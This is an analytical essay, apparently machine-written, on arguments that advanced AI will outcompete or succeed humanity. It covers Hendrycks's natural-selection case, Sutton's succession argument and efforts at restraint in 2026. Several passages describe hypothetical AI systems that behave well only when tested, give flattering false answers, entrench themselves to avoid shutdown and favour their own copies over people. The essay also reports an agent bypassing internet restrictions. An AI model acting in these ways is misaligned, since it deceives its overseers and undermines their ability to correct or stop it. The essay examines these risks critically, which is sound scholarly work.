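# Will advanced machine intelligence outcompete humanity? The arguments and the evidence

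## The claim and what would have to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as recognising faces, writing, planning and proving theorems. Since long before the field existed, some writers have expected machines to take over the leading role on Earth from humans. This is called succession, whether it happens by force or by consent. Most people who predict succession appeal to competition. They claim that sufficiently intelligent machines will outcompete humanity as a whole, meaning that the machines will gain resources or influence at humanity's expense.

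The popular version of the claim is that machines must eventually prevail, because they do not tire, age, panic or feel pity, and because companies and countries that use them beat those that hold back. Hendrycks (2023), who works at the Center for AI Safety, gives a more careful version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects competing firms and armed forces to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. He argues that the systems that spread best will be selfish in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they will promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Humanity could then lose control of its future. He calls the rise of selfish systems "likely", an important difference from the popular claim that machines must prevail, and devotes a good part of the paper to ways of preventing it.

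### Five premises

An argument that runs from clever machines to certain human defeat has to establish five things:

1. Machines will exceed humans in general intelligence, across the board and not only at particular tasks.
2. Machines and humans will compete for things that both need.
3. In that competition the more intelligent side will win.
4. Emotions and biological bodies are handicaps, so humans cannot make up the lost ground.
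5. Nothing will stop the process, deliberate human action included.

If machines never become generally superior to humans, they may still excel at some jobs while depending on people for the rest. That is enough to ruin a profession but hardly enough to displace humanity. If they do become superior but don't compete for anything humans need, they can surpass people without displacing them, as telescopes have done with astronomers' eyesight. And if intelligence doesn't decide contests, a brilliant machine that needs electricity might lose to less intelligent opponents who own the power stations.

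The argument depends least on the premise about emotions and bodies. Machines could win on price and speed even if feelings were useful to people. Hendrycks's scenario relies on AI labour being cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour. It also relies on the pace of change, since a human generation takes decades while many generations of AI systems might pass in minutes. The premise about emotions and bodies is needed to show that the machines' advantage would be permanent. If emotions help people to judge or cooperate, or if living bodies survive shocks that data centres do not, humans keep an advantage somewhere, and the claim that machines "must" outcompete humanity weakens to "may".

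Without the last premise, the argument is a warning rather than a prediction. Hendrycks must think the process can be stopped, because he proposes careful design of AI systems' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

If someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 77 per cent. This calculation covers only one argument for the conclusion. A false premise would weaken the case without proving the conclusion false, because machines might displace people in a way that doesn't depend on that premise, for example through systems that are no cleverer than humans but vastly more numerous.

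### How certain, and what outcome

If succession is inevitable, it will happen whatever people do, so one workable way of preventing it would refute the claim. If it is likely by default, it will probably happen unless people take deliberate steps against it. A critic of this second claim has to show either that the ordinary course of events leads elsewhere or that people are already taking those steps. Calling succession possible means only that nothing known rules it out. A coherent story is enough to support that, but writers sometimes treat one as support for a much stronger claim. Hendrycks avoids this by calling his own scenario hypothetical and far from certain. Someone who thinks succession is likely by default has a strong reason to fund research on preventing it, while someone convinced it is inevitable has little reason to do so.

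People also mean different things by losing. Extinction means no humans survive. Displacement means humans survive but lose land, income or positions to machines. Loss of control means people can no longer decide what AI systems do, correct them or switch them off. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a factory may replace its whole workforce in a country whose government still controls its machines, and a well-fed population may live under AI systems it cannot overrule. Humans could also go extinct without machines outlasting them for long. If somebody used AI to engineer a disease that killed everyone, the power stations would soon stop, and the computers would stop with them.

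### Intelligence, agents and fitness

The premises use words that have looser meanings in everyday speech. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, a definition that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent is a system that chooses its actions for their effect on some goal. A system with a bank account and instructions to run a marketing campaign is an agent in a much fuller sense than a chess program, which only chooses moves on a board. Rationality means choosing well given one's goals and beliefs, whatever those goals are, so a perfectly rational agent could devote itself to something trivial or cruel. A system without emotions is not necessarily rational; a pocket calculator has no emotions, but it doesn't make choices either.

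In biology, fitness is a variant's tendency to leave copies in a given environment, not the number it happens to leave. It has little to do with strength or cleverness. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when some heritable variants leave more copies than others. In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents in the ways that vary, and some variants are fitter than others.

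Suppose a lawn full of dandelions is mowed every week. Some of the plants flower on tall stalks and others close to the ground, and seeds from low plants tend to grow into low plants. The mower cuts off the tall flowers before they set seed but passes over the low ones, so after some years most of the dandelions are low. This change would stop if any one of three conditions were missing. If the plants were identical, mowing would not favour any of them. If height depended only on the soil, the survivors' seeds would grow as tall as before. Without mowing, low plants would have no advantage. Chance also affects which plants leave seeds. A low plant that a dog digs up leaves none, but it was as fit as its neighbours. The dandelions did not plan the change, and the owner, who wanted fewer dandelions, unintentionally made some of them harder to mow.

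The three conditions are not limited to living things, and Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems increasingly meet them. Their unit is the lineage, a line of systems in which later ones inherit weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code or design from earlier ones. Lineages multiply through deployment and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention.

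Even if that is right, it does not establish that AI will outcompete humanity, because selection among AI systems determines only which AI systems exist. Selection can make a lawn's dandelions grow lower over a century without harming the grass. The argument still has to show that AI systems and people draw on the same limited resources, and that what the systems gain, people lose.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

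The English writer Samuel Butler published the first well-known version in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines", a half-satirical letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he wrote that people were creating their own successors and that no philosophic mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy. This is the "inevitable" form of the claim, with loss of control as the outcome. Butler expected humans to live under machines much as horses and dogs live under humans, and to be treated kindly because the machines would depend on them. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty that they would prevail.

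Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, returned to the idea in a 1951 talk. He suggested that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing said little about how machines would pull so far ahead. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's argument bears on the first of the five premises,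 but hardly at all on the contest between humans and machines.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revived the idea of competition in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to win an evolutionary race against human biology, and he welcomed this because he regarded them as humanity's descendants.

Three years later the physicist Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin applied evolutionary thinking to artificial life, meaning programs and devices that reproduce. According to Lo and Zhao's summary of the essay, Farmer and Belin saw early artificial life-forms as partners that relied on humans to reproduce but could be followed by autonomous systems able to modify themselves. Such systems could evolve beyond human control, they argued, so people should act early to shape them. By 2023, when Hendrycks wrote, companies were selling AI systems in large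 numbers, so he could cite the market as a force that determines which designs spread.

### How common the argument is today

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers a rough measure. It analyses interviews with scientists, executives and writers on the Lex Fridman podcast. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI and split it into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. In the first version, from December 2025, two models did this independently and a third reconciled their answers. A September 2026 revision, which extends the material to episode 493 (March 2026), contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Of these, 106 are pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

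The researchers then grouped arguments that involve the same mechanism. In the table, a superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human, and a misaligned one pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

| Mechanism that pessimistic guests described | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | 7 | 6 |
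| Machines outlast biological humans over cosmic time | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive selection drives AI to dominance | 2 | 1 |

The catalogue's pessimistic mechanisms total 115 chains, and the three about succession, survival and selection account for just under a tenth of them. Only one guest made the strictly evolutionary argument. These numbers are small, come from one programme whose guests are not a random sample, and depend on where the models drew the boundaries between mechanisms. For instance, the chain about misaligned superintelligence ends with a system that "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", so the idea of a contest is more common than the bottom row suggests.

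To find what divides the two sides, Truong and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest point where their reasoning diverged. Across 7,477 pairs, about 40 per cent of those points concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts and 11 per cent values. One pair in the first version of the paper sets Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun holds that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while Yampolskiy holds that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Evidence can in principle bear on this kind of disagreement, but the researchers doubted that it could settle the deepest ones, such as whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous.

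### The main camps

Successionists, who take Moravec as their model, expect machines to take humanity's place and don't see this as a tragedy. Hendrycks and others who reason from natural selection fear that competition will spread selfish systems even if some developers build benign ones. Another group reasons from the systems' goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may acquire incentives to preserve themselves and gather resources. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that growing reliance on AI could gradually erode human influence.

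On the other side, ten of the guests whom Truong and colleagues studied saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, so they reject the first premise for now. LeCun and others who share his view accept that machines may become very capable but deny that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Eight guests saw the danger in the people who direct AI, because they regard the systems as tools without a will of their own. Lo and Zhao are among those who ask under what conditions humans and machines could both survive. In their mathematical model, selection can favour systems that help humans as long as those systems still need human support and people give that support to the ones that help.

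## The argument that replacement by machines is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the best-known living defender of the claim that machines will inevitably succeed humans. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, and in March 2025 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he predicted that people would build machines that surpass them and become the main force behind progress. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023), Sutton expected humanity to enjoy a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully.

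Sutton has also described a harsher outcome. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Displacement from existence would mean extinction, whereas in a comfortable retirement humanity would lose the leading role but survive. Sutton's argument for inevitability covers both outcomes and doesn't establish which to expect.

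### Sutton's four premises

He set the argument out most clearly in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

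Sutton concluded from four premises that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is "sort of inevitable". The first is meant to rule out a deliberate halt to AI development. The next two are meant to show that superintelligence will be built, and the last that it will gain power.

The second premise is hard to refute because it has no deadline. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton had earlier put the chance of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. If both dates passed without it, "eventually" could still be true. The premise may also be stronger than the argument needs, since engineers can build things they don't understand. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) describes current models as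 "cultivated" rather than fashioned, with inner workings that remain opaque.

That opacity also weakens Sutton's claim to Patel that the universe is passing from an age of replication to an age of design. He argued that animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and can therefore change it at will. But if people grow AI systems without understanding them, making these systems is more like having children than designing a bridge, and Sutton has less reason to expect that people will understand their successors.

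Games provide good evidence for the third premise. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, was stronger still. Human skill was not the upper limit in Go, and it would be an odd coincidence if the human brain marked the upper limit of intelligence in general.

Sutton offered no separate support for the fourth premise, and Patel accepted it along with the rest, yet the conclusion depends on it most. The most intelligent party might gain resources without taking them from anyone, as happens when an economy grows. It might also fail to gain them, and actual contests between species and between societies offer some evidence on whether it would. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than the popular claim about machines and humans, because it would come true even if people improved their own brains and no machine ever ruled anything.

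### Moravec's frontier and de Garis's war

Hans Moravec based his prediction that machines would succeed humans on economics. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) forecast general-purpose robots with roughly the abilities of reptiles by 2010, mammals by 2020, primates by 2030 and humans by 2040. Robots would then run industry so cheaply that nobody would pay for human labour. People would still be able to vote, and would use their votes to tax the robot companies and pay themselves pensions. By lowering the retirement age towards birth, they could eventually let everyone retire. Voters would also require companies to build something like the whole of corporate law into their robots' motives, so that the robots would not want to cheat.

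Humans remain in charge so far, but Moravec expected them to lose that position in space, where there would be no voters. Companies would move dangerous research to the asteroids to avoid taxes on Earth. When a parent firm failed, its division there would carry on and rewrite itself without human direction. People who had turned themselves into machines, giving up their legal status as humans and their right to live on Earth, would join these divisions. Moravec called both groups Exes. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten": another would take its matter and energy. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth. Exes would redesign themselves on purpose, but they could not foresee the behaviour of things more complex than themselves, so Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter".

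This story adds the mechanism missing from Sutton's fourth premise, which is open competition in a place without law. But the outcome also depends heavily on earlier decisions. In Moravec's scenario, the electorate chooses to let companies and converted humans leave, and he suggests that law-abiding companies might defend the planet against those that threaten it. A more cautious electorate could keep the frontier closed for as long as it could enforce the ban. Moravec gives reasons to expect that people would open it, but they show at most that succession is likely by default.

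In 1989, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that the question of which species should be dominant would come to govern world politics. In a later paper, *The Artilect War*, he imagined "artilects", artificial intellects with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He expected people to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who want to forbid building them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, the Cosmists see building artilects as humanity's destiny, while the Terrans fear that artilects might exterminate people as pests.

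De Garis predicted that a war between Cosmists and Terrans would kill billions of people late in this century. His forecast does not imply that machines will inevitably replace humanity, because the two sides would have no reason to fight unless the Terrans had some chance of winning.

### Dick's Intelligence Principle

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick applied the argument to the whole universe, proposing in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003) that most intelligence may already be artificial. He based this on what he called the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the drive to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Under this principle, a society that chooses not to improve its intelligence endangers itself, because others will improve theirs.

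Dick combined the principle with the age of the universe. He estimated that the first civilisations could be billions of years old. Culture changes far faster than biology, so a technological civilisation would need only about a thousand years to replace its biological minds with artificial ones. If civilisations last a billion years and stay biological for a thousand of them, only one in a million is biological at any given time.

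The one-in-a-million figure depends on the assumption that every long-lived civilisation makes the change. Dick acknowledged that this assumption had little support, writing that there was no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he was extrapolating from current trends. He also granted that Moravec and others might have underestimated the moral and ethical restraints on technology, but replied that such objections may lose their impact over time "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". This reply is circular. Moral restraint is the main evidence that a society might choose not to improve intelligence, and Dick sets it aside by assuming that societies always choose to improve it.

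He also quotes a more careful statement by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that a society which develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being controlled by them. The only escape they allowed was to keep the machines distinctly less intelligent than their makers and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. On this view, domination is inevitable only for those who build the machines and let them develop unchecked, which leaves open whether anyone has to build them.

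### What a silent sky shows

If machines normally replace the civilisations that build them, we might expect to see signs of this in the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation only slightly ahead of ours could send out self-reproducing probes, which would reach every part of the galaxy within a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. Nobody has seen such probes, so Tipler concluded that no other civilisations exist.

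Dick instead preferred the explanation that machine intelligences may be common but have little interest in talking to "embryonic biologicals like humans". That could be true, but then the most obvious test of the theory, looking for signals, could not count against it, because the theory would fit whether or not we found any.

Machine takeover cannot by itself explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations either. Machines that destroyed their makers would still be there, perhaps more visible than the makers had been. One also has to assume that the machines stay at home, hide or die out.

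The silence of the sky is weaker evidence against succession if there may have been no other civilisations to succeed. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed that realistic uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence leaves a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that civilisations always give rise to visibly expanding machines and that they never do, and that there is a 60 per cent chance that no other civilisation has arisen close enough to notice. Silence then has a probability of 60 per cent under the first theory and 100 per cent under the second, so observing it should lower confidence in the first from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. If that chance were 95 per cent instead of 60, confidence would fall only to about 49 per cent.

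Even this may overstate the effect, because observers might never evolve on a planet that expanding machines reached early. The silence is mild evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and regularly turn into expanding machines, but it has almost no bearing on whether machines will take over on Earth and then stay here.

### The thought that the universe never backs the loser

Many people find Sutton's fourth premise obvious because they think the weaker competitor always loses. In their view, humans are moody, slow and frail, so a more rational competitor must eventually displace them.

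If "the loser" means whoever lost, the thought is true by definition and predicts nothing. It would be just as true if the machines failed and people went back to farming. If "the loser" means the less rational side, the thought is a claim about the world that could be false and needs evidence. It seems both certain and informative only when people switch from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

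Philosophers of biology had the same dispute about "survival of the fittest". If the fittest are defined as those that survive, the phrase means "survival of the survivors". The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in his 1974 autobiography that Darwinism was an untestable "metaphysical research programme" rather than a scientific theory, partly because explaining survival by fitness came close to a tautology. He took back his verdict on natural selection in a 1977 lecture. He accepted that the theory could be stated in a testable form, and that its most sweeping form was false because chance also shapes evolution.

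Susan Mills and John Beatty provided a widely used solution in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They defined an organism's fitness as the number of offspring it can be expected to leave in a given environment because of its physical traits. An organism with a one-half chance of leaving four offspring and a one-half chance of leaving none has an expected number of two, however many it actually leaves. Fitness is then a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. This definition allows fitness to explain survival without being the same thing, but it also means that the fitter side can lose.

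An average can also mislead when conditions vary from year to year. A lineage that grows tenfold in nine years out of ten and dies out in the tenth has an average growth of ninefold a year, far better than a rival that doubles every year. But only the first lineage is certain to die out eventually.

J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical genetics, had already calculated in 1927 how often a better variant loses. Suppose a single new variant appears in a large population where others leave one copy each on average. It leaves 1 + s copies on average, where s is its advantage, and the actual number varies at random around that average according to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. Let p be the probability that its line survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if every copy's own line dies out, which gives

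1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When a variant's advantage, s, is small, its chance of establishing itself, p, is about 2s. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of establishing itself, and otherwise dies out by chance. In more than a third of cases, it leaves no copies in the first generation.

Haldane's result refutes the idea that the better variant always wins, but it offers humans only limited reassurance. A variant is most likely to die out while it is rare. If 100 copies each have a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, the probability that at least one line survives is about 87 per cent, and a company can install a new AI system on thousands of computers in a day. A variant that doubles on average in each generation survives about 80 per cent of the time even from a single copy. If chance eliminates a good design, engineers can invent it again.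 The calculation also assumes that the variant is fitter, and whether machines would be fitter than humans is in dispute.

Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a species better at surviving. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines "Ants 2.0", which have the bodies of ants and roughly the intelligence of pigeons but lack the instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails and care for their brood. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving no ants of either kind. Engineers could presumably give a machine whatever abilities it needed, but the hypothetical example shows that a more intelligent successor can replace its predecessor and then die out.

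### Luck and the replayed tape

The traits that help a species survive can change over longer periods. In *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* (1991), the palaeontologist David Raup distinguished three ways for species to disappear. In a "field of bullets", they die at random; in a "fair game", the better adapted survive; and in "wanton extinction", survival depends on traits, but not the ones that made species successful in normal times. He thought wanton extinction had mattered most in the mass extinctions. The large dinosaurs had been dominant for more than 100 million years, but they died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. Small mammals survived, probably helped by their size, their burrows and their undemanding diets.

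By the same reasoning, a machine lineage might outcompete people in a stable industrial economy and then die out in a shock that destroyed chip factories, while a different shock might wipe out humans. Raup's argument is a reason to be less confident about who will prevail in the long run, but it doesn't favour either side.

Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life were replayed from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, small accidents would send it down a different path, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris, an expert on the Cambrian fossils Gould wrote about, disagreed in *Life's Solution* (2003). He pointed out that evolution has repeatedly reached similar solutions from different starting points. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, and crows and apes separately evolved complex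 intelligence. He concluded that something like human intelligence was bound to appear eventually.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to both views. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain, and he has frozen samples of them at intervals since. All twelve came to grow faster in their new environment, much as Conway Morris would expect. After about 31,500 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports the results of restarting that population from its frozen ancestors. The ability reappeared only in bacteria taken from later generations, which suggests that an earlier, unpredictable mutation had made it possible.

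The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in a 1990s debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan that only one of the vast number of species on Earth had ever developed high intelligence, so evolution could hardly favour it strongly. Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* treats each man's position as incomplete on its own. Conway Morris gives reasons to think that intelligence will keep arising, which would support Sutton's second and third premises. But even if he is right, the inevitability claim also requires that each new intelligence must displace the last, and the crows and the apes are no evidence for that.

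### Whether humanity can act together

Sutton's first premise is easier to test, because people have been trying to restrain AI development for several years. The argument that they will fail rests on competition. As El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe it, if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue, and if the United States slowed down, China would not. They point out that more than 33,000 people signed a March 2023 call for a moratorium, but the industry carried on. However, they also describe technical progress as "a regulated construction" that politics and law can redirect.

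The record for 2026 is mixed. In February Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is an example of a firm acting on the race argument even though it worries about the risks.

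Later in the year, OpenAI did hold back. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. In September it went further after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company paused other training and use of its most capable models where these involved outside tools. OpenAI paused each time in response to its own problems, and no rival was bound to follow. These pauses show that a leading firm can stop for a while without being forced to, but they do not amount to collective restraint.

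Companies and governments have also tried to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By early October neither agreement had set a binding limit on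 what anyone may build.

This is good evidence for the modest version of Sutton's premise, that no authority governs AI development worldwide and that competition weakens restraint. But his argument needs the stronger claim that people cannot act together, which this evidence doesn't establish. States have sometimes agreed on a single prohibition while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals and no army depended on them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. To prevent succession permanently, restraint would have to last and survive cheating, and nothing done in 2026 comes close to showing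 that it would.

In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation instead. This advice is in tension with his premise, because a warning against central control makes sense only if somebody might achieve it.

### From "will win" to "ought to win"

The same abstract calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay, Google co-founder Larry Page similarly described digital life as the desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and wanted to let the best minds win. The essay called this a niche position in the AI world but said it has influential believers.

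The biologist T. H. Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He noted that "fittest" suggests "best", but in nature fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that moral progress. Huxley thought ethical progress meant combating the "cosmic process" of evolution rather than imitating it, though he knew how powerful that process was.

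If machines were certain to replace humanity, nobody would have a duty to prevent it, and it would be sensible to prepare for it. But certainty alone is no reason to welcome it. People make wills because they know they will die, and that knowledge gives them no reason to be glad of death. To show that people should be glad of machine successors, Sutton needs a moral argument, for instance that the machines would live better lives or do more good.

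He gave Patel the beginnings of one. He argued that humanity's record is poor, and that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. He also warned against "entitlement", the idea that those who came first should always have things their way. Patel answered that kinship is very little reason to welcome a successor. The Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were descendants. Disliking the present doesn't justify every change either. A Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar might have regretted what followed in 1917. Patel suggested instead treating AI somewhat as good parents treat children, without planning their careers but with real care that they grow up honest and refuse to do harm.

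Sutton partly agreed with him and said that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's first claim, because people can consent to succession only if they can also refuse it, in which case it is not inevitable.

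## The argument from natural selection

Moravec's account of how machines would gain power applied mainly to a lawless frontier in space. Hendrycks proposes a mechanism that could work on Earth, among the kinds of AI systems that companies already sell. He argues that competition makes it harder for people to decide what AI systems are like, so natural selection may come to dominate their development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and so he expects selfish systems to spread.

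### Variation, copying and success

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because an army, a bank and a person who wants an assistant will each adapt a general model to their own needs. New systems will also resemble earlier ones, which he calls retention. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs and data that worked last time. Finally, some systems will spread further than others, because more people buy them or more rivals imitate them.

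Hendrycks's example from outside biology is the web browser. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it, but people left it for faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread even to its main rival. The case shows that selection can act on software. But here selection benefited users, so Hendrycks needs further reasons to think that selection among AI systems will harm people.

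### Competition and delegation

Competition pushes people to give up control of AI systems. At first a company checks what its AI system produces. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals and lets the system hire and fire people. Companies that refuse to do this lose ground to competitors that do.

Armed forces face harsher competitive pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving AI more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons, but that they are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They might reasonably take the risk. But if both sides do so, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent.

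Hendrycks also sees the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero is stronger and more versatile, but its reasoning is harder to follow. Developers have accepted opacity in return for performance, and opaque systems are harder to check. But an opaque system is not necessarily selfish, so this history supports a narrower point than he needs.

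### Why selection might favour selfishness

Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon become rare, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

He gives several ways in which selfish behaviour could help an AI system to spread:

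- A system with orders not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one with orders never to break it.
- A system that a company has built deeply into its daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to be running next year.
- A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. If people reward answers they believe to be true, they will also reward false answers that match their own mistakes.

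The argument about extra options is weakened by the fact that a constraint can attract buyers. A bank that cannot watch every transaction might pay more for an agent that never breaks the law. Selection would then favour the stricter agent, if buyers could distinguish it from a less strict one. Hendrycks doubts that they could. Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests, and an AI system might similarly behave well only when tested. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. People who restrain themselves when others are watching still pass on their aggressive tendencies.

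Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He says a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, and that systems that help each other but not humans usually are too. Evidence that selection favours selfish AI may therefore show only that cheap software replaces clerks. He needs evidence about deception or the pursuit of power to support his warning that humanity could lose control of its future.

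### Whether altruism would extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without breeding. Hendrycks argues that each of the main explanations for such behaviour might not apply between AI systems and people.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this in 1964 as a rule:

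rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. A gene for helping a full sibling can therefore spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Between a person and an AI system r is roughly zero, so kin selection would not favour systems that help people. Between identical copies of one system r is 1, so selection could favour copies that sacrifice a great deal for each other. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AI systems nepotistic towards each other.

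Reciprocity means helping those who may return the favour, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. It works only while the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks compares future humans to ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because they gain little from it. Reciprocity could therefore protect people only as long as machines needed electricity, chips or legal permission from them.

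Group selection occurs when groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats. Hendrycks expects groups of only AI systems to do better than groups that also include humans, once humans add nothing to the group's performance. Selection between groups can also make members more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and violently attack outsiders.

Intelligent systems might instead reason their way to morality. Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and systems that know them act on them. The second condition could fail if, for example, a powerful system that wanted to maximise total pleasure decided that humans use too much space and energy, and replaced them with digital minds.

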